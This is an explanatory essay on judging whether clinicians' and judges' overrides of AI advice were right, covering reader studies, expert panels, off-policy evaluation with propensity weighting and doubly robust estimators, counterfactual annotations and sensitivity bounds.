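In Yi, Chae and colleagues' *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnosed 100 photographs of eardrums as showing one of two diseases or neither. Three months later they repeated the task with an AI's diagnosis shown. Their first diagnosis serves as a provisional decision, and it differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings. After seeing the AI's diagnosis, they accepted it in 395 of these readings and were right in 95.9% of them. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 31.7%.

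Clinicians may have rejected the advice in the harder cases, where the AI was also more likely to be wrong, so the 64-point gap in accuracy may not be due to rejecting it. The fair comparison is with the AI's own accuracy on the same 104 readings.

Yi and colleagues don't give that figure, but their other results set limits on it. The AI misread 5 of the 100 images, which makes 65 wrong answers across 13 clinicians. Clinicians accepted 16 of these and correctly rejected 33, which leaves at most 16 cases where they rejected a wrong answer but were also wrong themselves. Clinicians were wrong in 71 of their 104 rejections, so the AI was right in at least 55 of those 71 cases, and possibly in all of them. The same calculation works for each group of clinicians.

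| | Rejections | Clinician right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 26 | 11 | 13 to 15 |
| Senior residents | 30 | 14 | 10 to 16 |
| Junior residents | 48 | 8 | 32 to 40 |
| All | 104 | 33 | 55 to 71 |

The clinicians could partly tell when the AI was wrong. Only 4% of the advice they accepted was wrong, compared with at least 32% of the advice they rejected. But they would have made between 22 and 38 more correct diagnoses if they had accepted all of the advice. Almost all of that loss came from the junior residents. The professors lost between two and four correct diagnoses by rejecting advice, and the senior residents may have gained a few.

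All this depends on the "known" answer, which in this study is the shared opinion of two ear specialists. The researchers discarded any image the two disagreed on and did not record how many they discarded. They also trained the AI on images the same two specialists had labelled. A professor who sees something both specialists missed is therefore marked wrong, and an AI that has learned to imitate them is marked right. The clinicians also spent a median of three seconds on each image, so they may not have thought very carefully before rejecting the AI's answer.

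Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, had a firmer standard. They showed 22 doctors videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, and pathologists had examined tissue from every case. The paper breaks down 1,034 decisions that doctors made first without the AI and then with it:

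| | Doctor's final decision right | Doctor's final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 715 | 165 |
| AI wrong | 55 | 99 |

If we treat each decision as a yes-or-no diagnosis, doctors went against the AI 220 times and were right 55 times, or 25%. Roser and colleagues suggest that doctors would have assessed around 16% more cases correctly if they had trusted the AI blindly. That figure corresponds to the 165 cases in which they rejected good advice, but blind trust would also have made them wrong in the 55 cases in which they rejected bad advice. The net gain would have been 110 decisions, or about 11%.

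Reader studies can therefore show clearly whether overrides were right, but they exclude one of the main reasons to allow overrides, which is that the clinician may have useful information the AI lacks. In these studies, the clinician sees the same image or video as the AI and cannot talk to the patient or ask for another test. Hospital doctors might do better than these results suggest when they have such information, or worse when they are tired late in a shift.

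### Agreement with a panel

Many medical decisions can't be checked against a tissue sample. In cancer care, a tumour board of specialists meets to choose each patient's treatment, and researchers often test an AI by measuring how frequently it agrees with the board. Liu, Wang and He (2026) reviewed this work in *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* and found agreement of 62% to 76% across several types of cancer. They warn that agreement doesn't show that either side was correct. Boards make mistakes, and they sometimes depart from an AI's advice for good reasons that nobody gave the AI, such as a patient's other illnesses or wishes.

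The agreement rate alone can't show whether the board or the AI is more accurate. Suppose there are two possible treatments, the board picks the better one 90% of the time and the AI 80%, and their errors are unrelated. They agree in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases. If their accuracy rates are swapped, they still agree in 74% of cases.

The problem is worse for judging overrides. If the board's choice counts as correct by definition, then so does every override of the AI, and the study can't test whether the overrides were right.

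A panel that reviews the first decision avoids this circularity, because it can side with either the human or the computer. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Experts* (Alé-Chilet, Atal and colleagues, 2022) studied such a panel at a Chilean insurer that covers workplace accidents. A doctor decides whether each injury is work-related, and a committee at the clinic can reverse the decision the next day. In late 2019, the insurer introduced an alert at 25 of its 82 clinics, chosen at random. The alert warned doctors when they entered a diagnosis that had rarely qualified for coverage.

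For these diagnoses, the alert reduced approvals by 3.9 percentage points from about 35%, and it reduced the committee's reversals by 1.9 points from about 3%. The committee didn't know which cases had come with an alert, so it couldn't favour doctors who had followed one. Alé-Chilet and colleagues conclude that the alert improved doctors' decisions.

The committee reversed a refusal in only 0.3% of visits, so an alert that leads doctors to refuse more claims will tend to reduce reversals, whether or not the refusals are right.

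In 1,000 cases, the alert led to 39 fewer approvals and 19 fewer reversals. If doctors had dropped 39 of their 350 approvals at random, reversals would have fallen by only about 3, so the alert did steer them away from claims that the committee would have rejected. But about 20 of the 39 approvals would have stood. Those workers lost coverage for claims the committee would have accepted, which the reversal rate doesn't reflect. The estimate of 39 is imprecise, so the true number of workers who lost coverage this way could be much smaller or larger than 20.

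When an approval stands, that is also weak evidence that the approval was right. The committee reviews cases in an order set by an algorithm and stops when its time runs out, so it may never have looked at the claim. Its members (the clinic's head physician, the clinic's administrative manager and an assistant) all work for the insurer. They can judge whether a decision fits the insurer's practice, but a decision that fits may still be wrong about whether the worker was hurt on the job.

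### Asking experts for the missing outcome

These panels all judge the decision, but experts can also try to estimate the counterfactual outcome. The most thorough attempt concerns patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. Doctors often withdraw life support because they expect a patient not to recover, and once the patient dies, no one can observe whether they were right. No AI advised on these decisions, but the same kind of outcome is missing when a judge detains a defendant whom an AI recommended releasing.

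Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, examined 2,391 patients at one US centre. For 1,431 of them, the records were not enough to tell whether the patient might have recovered, because doctors had limited or withdrawn treatment or the patient had died of organ failure or another arrest. The share of all patients with the potential for a good outcome therefore ranges from 26%, if none of the 1,431 would have recovered, to 86%, if all of them would have.

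To narrow that range, the researchers recruited 38 international experts, who spent 1,032 hours reviewing the cases in groups of three or four. The experts saw a summary of each case, the original brain scans and recordings of brain activity, and could ask for more details from the patient's record. Each expert then separately estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive if treatment had continued. The answers ranged from "no chance" to "more likely than not".

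Every expert put the chance below 1% in 36.2% of cases, and every expert put it at 1% or more in 15.9%. In the other 47.9%, the experts disagreed about whether it was below 1%. They agreed much less than reviewers did in most of the alert studies, probably because they had no written criteria for deciding what to conclude.

Elmer and colleagues' main finding is that in 63.8% of cases, at least one expert saw a chance of 1% or more. That figure depends on how many experts review each case. If each expert independently had a 30% probability of giving such an answer, at least one would do so in 66% of cases with three experts and in 83% with five. The figure also depends on the threshold, and drops to 14.2% when the threshold is 10%.

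To test the experts, the researchers showed them 34 cases again at least a year later, and the typical expert gave the same answer. The researchers also included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome. The median estimate of these patients' chance of recovery was in the highest category, above 50%, and no estimate was below the 25% to 50% category.

These tests show that the experts were consistent and could recognise patients who did well, but not whether a patient they gave a 2% chance of recovery had a 2% chance. Checking that would require continuing treatment for many patients, because among 300 people who each had a 1% chance, only about three would recover.

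The estimates may also be too low. The experts knew that the 1,431 patients had died. They had also trained in hospitals where doctors withdraw treatment from patients who look hopeless, so they had rarely seen such a patient recover. Experts from the hospital that had treated the patients gave somewhat lower estimates than outsiders did, possibly out of loyalty to their colleagues' decisions or because they knew more about how the hospital works.

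Expert estimates can still expose a disagreement that testing on known outcomes would miss. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* compares models that predict recovery, using the experts' answers for 1,429 of these patients. One model was trained only on patients with known outcomes, and another was also trained to match the experts. Among patients with known outcomes, the two were almost equally good at ranking those who recovered above those who did not. But for patients with unknown outcomes, the first model's predictions differed from the experts' average by 41 percentage points, and the second's by 5.

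The first model estimated much higher chances of recovery for these patients than the experts did. Its estimates may have been too high, since most of the patients in its training data had recovered. The second model's estimates were closer to the experts', but this made them much less accurate for patients whose outcomes were known. If a doctor rejected the first model's advice to continue treatment, the experts would probably agree with the doctor, and the patient's death would seem to confirm that the doctor was right.

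One possible check is to study places where law or custom stops doctors from withdrawing life support, because more patients there live long enough to show whether they will recover. Elmer and colleagues caution that even there, doctors may treat a patient less intensively once they expect the patient to die.

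## Can past decisions be reweighted to test a different rule?

Past records usually contain many cases in which people did what the AI advised. *Off-policy evaluation* uses the outcomes of those cases to estimate what would have happened if people had always followed the advice. A "policy" is any rule for making decisions. The evaluation is "off-policy" because it uses data from one rule (people deciding as they saw fit) to evaluate another (always following the advice).

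The cases in which people followed the advice may not be typical, so we can't simply average their outcomes. Suppose an AI recommends either a standard or a stronger antibiotic for each of 1,000 patients, and a treatment fails if the infection hasn't cleared within a week. Doctors follow the AI in 95% of ordinary cases and 25% of complicated ones.

| Cases | Doctor followed the AI | Failures | Doctor overrode the AI | Failures |
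|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 ordinary | 760 | 76 (10%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| 200 complicated | 50 | 20 (40%) | 150 | 45 (30%) |

Doctors followed the AI in 810 cases, and 96 of those treatments (11.9%) failed. But only 50 of the 810 were complicated, compared with a fifth of all cases, so this failure rate makes the AI look too good.

### Inverse propensity weighting

*Inverse propensity weighting* corrects the mix. Each case in which the doctor followed the AI also stands in for similar cases in which the doctor didn't. Its weight is 1 divided by the propensity, which is the probability that the doctor follows the AI in a case of that kind. The weight is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, for ordinary cases and 1/0.25, or 4, for complicated ones. The 76 failures in ordinary cases then count as 80, and the 20 in complicated cases also count as 80. The estimated failure rate for "always follow the AI" is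 160/1,000, or 16%. The doctors' actual rate was 149/1,000, or 14.9%, so their overrides seem to have prevented 11 failures.

To write this as a formula, let F = 1 if the doctor followed the AI and F = 0 if not. Let e(X) be the probability of following the AI in a case with recorded facts X. The estimate from n cases is

(1/n) × the sum of F × Y / e(X).

Among cases with the same recorded facts, doctors follow the AI in a share e(X) of them. The average of F × Y is therefore e(X) times the average outcome in the cases where they followed it. Dividing by e(X) leaves that average outcome. If doctors' reasons for following the AI are unrelated to how patients would fare, that average is also what we would have seen if they had followed it every time.

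A hospital might prefer a narrower rule, such as following the AI in ordinary cases and leaving complicated ones to the doctor. In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) define the general weight as the probability of the decision under the new rule divided by its probability under the old one. Nothing changes for complicated cases, so each keeps its real outcome with a weight of 1. The estimate is 80 failures in ordinary cases and 65 in complicated ones, for an overall failure rate of 14.5%. This is slightly better than either the doctors' actual record or always following the AI.

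### How much data is left?

Large weights make an estimate less reliable. One extra failure among the 50 complicated cases where doctors followed the AI would raise the estimate by 0.4 percentage points, about four times as much as an extra failure in an ordinary case. If doctors had followed the AI in only 5% of complicated cases, the weight would be 20, and one extra failure would raise the estimate by 2 percentage points.

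The *effective sample size* summarises this loss:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For "always follow the AI", the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,642, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/1,642, or about 609. The estimate is roughly as precise as one from 609 equally weighted cases. The effective sample size for the narrower rule is higher, about 960, because that rule keeps the doctors' decisions in the kinds of cases where doctors often disagreed with the AI.

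The effective sample size of 609 still overstates how much evidence we have about overrides. Of the 190 overrides, 150 were in complicated cases, and everything we know about how the AI's advice works in those cases comes from 50 patients. An auditor should therefore calculate the effective sample size separately for the kinds of cases where overrides are common.

*An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* shows the benefit of a narrower rule in real data. Its rule for treating dangerously low blood pressure gives advice only where several treatments appear reasonable for similar patients. The effective sample sizes were 705 to 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. Earlier attempts to find treatment rules in the same data had kept a few hundred patients or fewer. But the samples are larger because the study doesn't test advice that doctors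 would nearly always reject.

### The doubly robust estimator

Another approach, which machine-learning researchers call the direct method, is to build a model that predicts the outcome if the doctor follows the AI, and average its predictions over all cases. The earlier bail example, where jailed defendants are assumed to reoffend at the same rate as similar released ones, is a simple version. The direct method avoids large weights, but any systematic error in the model biases the estimate.

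The *doubly robust* estimator combines the two. Let m(X) be the model's prediction for a case with recorded facts X. The estimate is

(1/n) × the sum of [m(X) + F × (Y − m(X)) / e(X)].

Doubly robust estimation starts with a model's prediction of how each case would turn out if the doctor followed the AI. It then measures the prediction errors in the cases where doctors did follow the AI, weights those errors to represent all cases, and uses them to correct the overall estimate.

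Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, show that the bias of a doubly robust estimate is the average product of two errors: the outcome model's error and 1 − (true propensity / estimated propensity). If either error is zero, so is the bias.

Suppose, for complicated cases, the model predicts a 30% failure rate when the truth is 40%, and the analyst puts the propensity at 20% when it is 25%. Weighting alone gives each of the 20 failures a weight of 5, which makes the estimated failure rate 100/200, or 50%. The doubly robust estimate is 30% + (25/20) × (40% − 30%), or 42.5%. This is 2.5 percentage points from the truth, compared with 10 for the model alone and 10 for weighting alone.

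If the propensity and the outcome model are both wrong, the doubly robust estimate can still be worse than the model's estimate alone. For example, if the analyst put the propensity at 5%, the weight would be 20 and the doubly robust estimate would be 80%, while the model's estimate would still be only ten points off.

A reasonable model also reduces the noise. When the propensity is correct, the model that is ten points off lowers the variance of each complicated case's contribution from 1.44 under plain weighting to 0.99. A perfect model would lower it only to 0.96, because we'd still have just 50 real outcomes to check it against.

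Dudík, Langford and Li tested the method on nine public data sets in which every right answer was known. In each case, they hid the result of all but one randomly chosen option. Weighting and the doubly robust estimator were unbiased, but the direct method was not. The doubly robust estimator was also less noisy than weighting. However, because the researchers chose the options at random, they knew every propensity exactly and no hidden reasons affected the choices.

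### What the estimators require

**Decision probabilities.** When software makes the original decisions, it can record the probability of each one, which Dudík, Erhan and colleagues call "perfect logging". Nobody has such a record for a doctor or judge, so analysts have to estimate how often people follow the AI in similar cases. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) warns that the final estimate depends critically on how well analysts do this. A later section covers better record-keeping, which could help.

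Analysts also need to know what the AI would have recommended in each past case. This is easy for a fixed scoring formula but harder for a language model whose answers may vary. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a system with an exact formula for the probability of each treatment. The system writes its explanation only after choosing the treatment, so the explanation can't change the choice.

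Reweighting requires **overlap**, meaning that people sometimes followed the AI in every kind of case the new rule covers. If doctors had overridden it in all 200 complicated cases, the weighting formula would count no failures among those patients, as if the AI's advice never failed there, and put the overall failure rate at 8%. A model could predict what would have happened if doctors had followed the AI, but there would be no outcomes to check the prediction against. People who consistently override the AI are therefore the hardest to assess, even if they have a good reason to do so.

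Reweighting requires that there be **no hidden reasons** for following or overriding the AI, which is the unconfoundedness condition from earlier. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that calling a decision probability a propensity doesn't make this condition hold. Rawat also lists a simpler requirement, consistency, which means that the recorded outcome belongs to the decision actually taken. A log would violate it by recording an alert as accepted when the doctor reordered the drug an hour later.

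### Why overrides are a hard case

The condition of no hidden reasons fails when people override the AI because of useful private information.

In the antibiotic example, doctors followed the AI in 50 complicated cases, and its choice failed in 40% of them. Weighting assumes that its choice would also have failed in 40% of the 150 complicated cases in which doctors overrode it. Suppose, however, that the doctors had asked patients about earlier infections and switched drugs whenever the AI recommended one that had failed before. The AI's choice might then have failed in 105 of those 150 cases, or 70%. Its true overall failure rate would be 20.5%, and the overrides would have prevented 56 failures rather than the 11 estimated by weighting.

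The error could also go the other way. Perhaps doctors overrode the AI when patients looked well, and the AI's choice would have failed in only 30 of the 150 cases. The AI's true failure rate would then be 13%, and the overrides would have caused 19 failures. The hospital's records would be the same in both situations.

Adding more patients wouldn't help, because the estimate would just converge on 16%. The effective sample size wouldn't reveal the problem. The doubly robust estimator wouldn't help either, because its model and its weights use the same file. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, stress that no statistical check can confirm that the data include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. People who know the work have to judge whether something important is missing.

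Reweighting can still show that the AI is wrong about a whole kind of case. If complicated infections usually respond better to the other drug, and doctors' choices within that group are close to arbitrary, comparing 40% with 30% is informative. But reweighting can't show whether doctors were good at identifying which of those patients needed the other drug.

Analysts can test how much an estimate would change if the assumptions failed by a given amount. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) does this in a sepsis simulator, where one estimate of a policy's value fell from 0.53 to 0.34 as the allowed departure from the assumptions grew.

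### Sequences of decisions

Many medical decisions come in sequences, which makes overlap much harder to achieve. The most studied example is sepsis, in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. Doctors repeatedly decide how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give. Researchers have used reinforcement learning, a method for learning good sequences of decisions, to derive treatment rules from hospital records.

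To find out what would happen if doctors always followed such a rule, we need patients whose doctors followed it at every step. The probability of that is the product of the propensities at each step. If doctors agree with the rule 90% of the time at each of 13 steps, they agree throughout for about 25% of patients. If they agree 70% of the time, they agree throughout for only about 1%, and each of those patients gets a weight of about 100.

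Gottesman and colleagues used data on 19,275 intensive care patients to show how few usable cases reweighting can leave. They divided each stay into four-hour intervals and allowed five levels of each of two treatments, giving 25 options per interval. They derived a rule from 80% of the patients and tested it on the other 3,855. On average, only 25 of these had been treated as the rule advised throughout. The researchers call this the effective sample size, but it counts all patients with a weight above zero. The formula given earlier would give the same number or a smaller one.

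Those 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 intervals compared with 13 for all patients. Even a rule that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched the treatment of only 167 patients from start to finish.

With so little usable data, the estimates were close to meaningless. One standard method ranked "never treat anyone" above every other policy tested, including the doctors' own. The only patients who fit that rule had received neither fluids nor vasopressors, and they were less ill to begin with. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* similarly warns that a policy of withholding treatment from critical patients could get a misleadingly high score.

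Using a model to predict outcomes didn't solve the problem. In Gottesman and colleagues' data, 21% of patients died, but the model's estimate implied that every patient would survive under the learned rule. The doubly robust estimate also favoured the learned rule over the doctors' decisions, partly because it relied on the model's overly optimistic predictions. That advantage disappeared with a weighting method that used no model.

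The result can also depend on which patients an analyst treats as similar. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups and learned a treatment rule from them. When they repeated this with different random starting points for the sorting, the new rules matched the first on only about 26% of treatment choices.

Some researchers had avoided weighting by checking whether patients did better when their doctors' doses were closer to the recommended ones. On a graph, deaths formed a U shape, with the fewest where the doctor's dose matched the rule's. Gottesman and colleagues got the same shape from a rule that chose doses at random and from one that never treated anyone. The never-treat rule always recommends a dose of zero, so its graph shows only that sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often.

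These difficulties persist in recent work:

- *EHR-MPC* (2026) still reports a weighted estimate so that readers can compare it with earlier sepsis studies, but notes that it becomes very noisy when the new policy differs much from the doctors'. It also tests its policy on simulated patients, which makes the result depend on how realistic the simulation is.
- *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses regressions to test whether closer agreement with a policy goes with better outcomes. This has the same weakness as the U-shaped graph unless the regression fully captures how ill each patient was.
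- *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) found that about 72% of sepsis patients had incomplete treatment records for the period studied, mostly because they left intensive care early. Patients who leave early have usually improved, so dropping them would distort the comparison.

Gottesman and colleagues recommend testing policies that stay close to what doctors already do. This makes the estimate more reliable but limits what we can learn about overrides, because the advice doctors reject most often is the hardest to test.

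### Adding expert guesses

Experts can help fill in missing outcomes by estimating what would have happened under the decision not taken. Researchers call these estimates *counterfactual annotations*. The experts who reviewed comatose patients after cardiac arrest gave such estimates, and the question here is how to combine them with observed outcomes.

Adding each guess to the data as if it were another patient would make the estimate wrong even if every guess were perfect. If experts annotated the 150 overrides in complicated cases, the data would seem to contain 350 complicated cases out of 1,150, or 30% instead of 20%.

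*Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) avoids this by giving each patient a total weight of 1, divided between the real outcome and experts' guesses about the options not taken. It then recalculates the propensities to reflect how often the data contain either a real outcome or a guess for each option. If each patient involves a single decision, experts annotate every untaken option, and all options get equal weight, the estimate for "always follow the AI" uses the real outcome where the doctor followed the AI and the expert's guess where the doctor didn't.

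Tang and Wiens used a sepsis simulator to test a version of reweighting for sequences of decisions, with 50 data sets of 1,000 simulated patients each. The simulator allowed them to calculate every policy's true value, on a scale from −1 to 1, and compare it with the estimates.

| Method | Typical error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting without annotations | 0.113 | 77 |
| Correct annotations added as extra patients | 0.128 | 207 |
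| New method, correct annotations | 0.013 | 994 |
| New method, annotations that assume usual care afterwards | 0.070 | 994 |
| The same annotations after a correction | 0.028 | 994 |

The last two rows deal with a practical difficulty that arises when there is a sequence of decisions. The expert should predict what would happen if the patient were treated according to the AI's policy now and for the rest of the stay. Doctors would find it more natural to imagine one different dose followed by their usual care. Predicting that outcome instead increases the error fivefold, although Tang and Wiens remove most of the increase by using the existing data to estimate the difference between the two predictions.

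The simulator, rather than people, supplied the annotations in these tests. Collecting them from people could be very expensive. With 25 options and an average of 13 intervals per patient, annotating every untaken option for Gottesman and colleagues' 19,275 patients would take about six million annotations.

### Biased annotators

A bias that annotators share doesn't cancel out the way random errors tend to. Under Tang and Wiens' method with equal weights, the estimate's bias for a single decision is the annotators' bias multiplied by the share of cases where people overrode the AI. Suppose experts underestimate the failure rate of the AI's choice by ten percentage points. The estimated failure rate for following the AI will then be 0.5 points too low for ordinary cases and 7.5 points too low for complicated ones. Overall, it will fall from 16% to 14.1%, below the doctors' 14.9%, and the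 hospital would conclude that the overrides did harm when they had helped.

*CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of adding annotations to the doubly robust estimator. The safest is to use annotations only in the outcome model and calculate the weighted correction from real outcomes. The correction then removes the annotators' bias on average, if the analyst knows the propensities and there is overlap. If the correction also uses annotations, their bias carries over into the estimate.

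The safer method can't make up for a complete lack of overlap. If doctors never follow the AI in complicated cases, there are no real outcomes with which to correct the experts' annotations. Tang and Wiens' method can still produce an estimate, but for those cases it relies entirely on the annotations, so any bias in them goes uncorrected.

Mandyam and colleagues also tested their method on hospital records of potassium treatment. They used data from patients without kidney disease to evaluate how doctors treated patients who had it. A language model supplied the annotations. With 100 annotations, the safer method had the lowest error of all the methods tested, even though the researchers had to estimate the propensities.

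### Spending a limited budget

Language models could make annotation much cheaper. In *APRIL*, Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025) asked five models to predict patients' blood levels after different doses of potassium or sodium. They then used data from patients on low doses to evaluate the treatment of patients on high doses, so there was little overlap. The annotations reduced the error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. The benefit levelled off after about 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium, and averaging two models' answers was no better than using the best model alone.

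However, a blood level a few hours after a dose is fairly predictable, much more so than whether a patient will survive sepsis or a defendant will return to court.

In *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026) study how to spend a fixed budget on annotation sources that differ in cost, bias and noise. They use the safer estimator from *CANDOR*, so with known propensities and overlap, bias in the annotations makes the estimate noisier but doesn't shift it on average. An annotation is worth buying only if it removes more noise from the estimate than its bias adds.

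For a single kind of case and one source, a first annotation doesn't hurt as long as

bias² ≤ (1 − e) × [(k + 1)/k × σ² − Δ].

Here e is the propensity, k is the number of real outcomes available for building the model, σ² is their variance, and Δ is how much more variable the annotations are than real outcomes. In the antibiotic example, if Δ is zero, a first annotation helps in complicated cases (e = 0.25, k = 50) when its bias is below about 43 percentage points. In ordinary cases (e = 0.95, k = 760), the bias must be below about 7 points. A source with a bias between these limits could therefore be useful for complicated cases but harmful for ordinary ones.

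Buying more annotations from a useful source can also do harm. With a ten-point bias, the best number of annotations for the complicated cases is about 11, and buying 50 would be worse than buying none. If the bias is below about four points, every further annotation helps. Xiang and colleagues describe very noisy sources that help only in large batches, and sources that never help. Mixing two sources can be better than using either alone if one tends to be too high and the other too low.

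The researchers propose an algorithm that divides the annotation budget across sources and kinds of case. Compared with using no annotations, it reduced the mean squared error by 20.58% in a synthetic medical example and by 10.77% in an education example with three language models as annotators. When the researchers had to estimate each source's quality from a small pilot, the reductions were 19.13% and 8.47%. Because these are squared errors, the typical error fell by only about 4% to 11%. The method covers only single decisions, not sequences of decisions such as those in sepsis treatment.

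Protection against biased annotators has another drawback when doctors have private information. Suppose the annotators learn about the patients' earlier infections and correctly estimate that the AI's choice would have failed in 70% of the 150 complicated cases in which doctors overrode it. If they also assess the ordinary cases correctly, Tang and Wiens' method with equal weights gives the true overall failure rate of 20.5%. The safer estimator returns to 16%, because it bases its correction on the 50 complicated cases in which doctors followed the AI, and only 40% of those treatments failed. It makes the same correction whether the annotators are biased or know something about the other 150 patients that isn't in the file.

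## How much can be said without assuming the human's reasons are on file?

If we don't assume the human's reasons are on file, we can usually give only a range of answers. The ends of the range, called bounds, are the lowest and highest values that fit the data and the assumptions we do make.

### Worst-case bounds

The range is widest when we assume nothing about the missing outcomes. In the earlier example of 1,000 defendants, the AI's misconduct rate was between 13.5% and 23.5%, depending on u, the number of people who would have offended if released, out of the 80 the judge jailed against the AI's advice. The judge's rate was 16.5%.

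Collecting more cases wouldn't narrow this range, because its width of 10 percentage points is the share of the AI's 800 recommended releases that the judge blocked. When a judge makes equal numbers of harsh and lenient overrides, worst-case bounds can hardly ever show whether the overrides helped. Here, the 80 people jailed against advice could have been either more or less likely to offend than the 80 released against advice, unless none or all of those released offended.

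An analyst can also make the range wider than necessary. Suppose we compare the judge and the AI by their share of right decisions, where jailing someone is right if that person would have offended. This measure includes the 120 people both would jail, whose outcomes are also missing. Taken separately, the judge's share is between 66.8% and 86.8%, and the AI's is between 63.6% and 83.6%. If we subtract one range from the other, it seems that the AI could be anywhere from 23.2 points worse than the judge to 16.8 points better.

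But the first of those extremes assumes that all 120 would offend when we score the judge and that none would when we score the AI. They are the same 120 people, so their outcomes cancel. The AI's advantage is (48 − 2u)/1,000, which runs from −11.2 to +4.8 points, a range of 16 points instead of 40.

*Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) turns this cancellation into a general method. It suits overrides well, because the decisions of a person working with an AI differ from those of the AI alone only where the person overrides it. The method doesn't narrow some comparisons, for example of misconduct rates among released people, because those rates never involved the 120.

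### Sensitivity analysis

Worst-case bounds allow for the possibility that all 80 people jailed against advice would have offended, or that none would, though few people would believe either. Sensitivity analysis rules out such extremes by limiting how far the missing outcomes can differ from the recorded ones, then shows how the conclusion changes as that limit changes.

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, give a general version. Among people with the same recorded facts x, let r(x) be the offending rate of those whom judges released and q(x) the share whom judges jailed. Let δ(x) be the offending rate the jailed people would have had, minus r(x). If judges had released everyone with those facts, the offending rate would have been

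r(x) + q(x) × δ(x).

We know r(x) and q(x) but not δ(x). Reweighting assumes that δ(x) is zero, which means that the judge's reasons are on file or don't matter. The worst-case bounds allow the jailed people's rate to be anything from 0% to 100%. A middle option is to assume that their rate lies between two multiples of r(x).

For simplicity, suppose the 800 people the AI would release all have the same recorded facts. Then r is 15% and q is 10%. The table shows what follows from different limits.

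| Offending rate of those jailed against advice, relative to those released as advised | u | AI's misconduct rate | Effect of the judge's overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 12 | 15% | More misconduct |
| 1 to 1.5 times | 12 to 18 | 15% to 15.75% | More misconduct |
| 1 to 2 times | 12 to 24 | 15% to 16.5% | Break even at best |
| 1 to 3 times | 12 to 36 | 15% to 18% | Unknown |
| No limit | 0 to 80 | 13.5% to 23.5% | Unknown |

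The overrides reduced misconduct only if the people jailed against advice were more than twice as likely to offend as those released as advised. Rambachan and colleagues call this kind of threshold a "breakdown" level. They apply the idea to personal loans at an Australian bank, where a credit score appeared more accurate for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones, and calculate how much hidden information would eliminate that difference.

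Setting the lower limit at 1 also assumes that the judge did no worse than chance in choosing whom to jail. A judge who mistakes nervousness for guilt might pick people who are less risky than average, and u could then be below 12.

Other methods limit how much private information can affect decisions, rather than how much outcomes can differ. The *marginal sensitivity model* assumes that private information changes the odds of a decision by at most a factor of Λ. Suppose judges jail 10% of people with a certain file, which is odds of 1 to 9. If Λ is 2, then for any person with that file, the chance of jail given everything the judge knows is between about 5% and 18%. The people in jail would therefore offend between half and twice as often as those released, which puts u between 6 and 24.

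Rambachan and colleagues show that several such models translate into limits on outcomes. They find limits on decisions harder to think about, because someone has to say how strongly an unknown fact swayed a judge or doctor years ago. This is harder still in lending, where an outcome may be missing because the bank refused the loan or because the applicant turned it down, so the limit would have to cover both the bank's reasons and the applicant's.

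### Who chooses the limits?

Whoever chooses the limits can decide the conclusion, because the court's records are consistent with different choices. For example, a company selling the AI could set the upper limit at 1.5 and conclude that judges should stop overriding it, while an association of judges could set the limit at 3 and conclude that nobody knows whether they should.

Publishing the breakdown level makes this kind of manoeuvre harder. If an auditor reports that the overrides helped only if the judge could pick out people at least twice as risky as the rest, people who know the court can say whether a judge learns that much in a short hearing. Requiring auditors to set the limits before seeing which verdict they produce would also help.

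Some limits can come from evidence such as a *proxy outcome*, a related result that we can observe whatever the decision was. A bank that refuses someone a loan may still find out whether the person defaulted on a credit card. Suppose the card record matches the loan result for 90% of approved applicants, and 25% of refused applicants defaulted on a card. If the two would also match for 90% of refused applicants, between 15% and 35% of them would have defaulted on the loan. But loan officers may have refused these applicants because they knew something that made the card record misleading, and then the 90% figure wouldn't hold for them. The records of more lenient judges who receive similar cases can also provide limits, which the next section examines.

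Guerdan and colleagues apply a chosen limit to data on about 48,000 patients whom doctors considered for a programme of extra care. The doctors saw an algorithm's risk score and could also talk to the patient. The researchers compared the doctors' decisions with a rule that would enrol patients using the algorithm alone. They used the marginal sensitivity model because the data didn't identify individual doctors.

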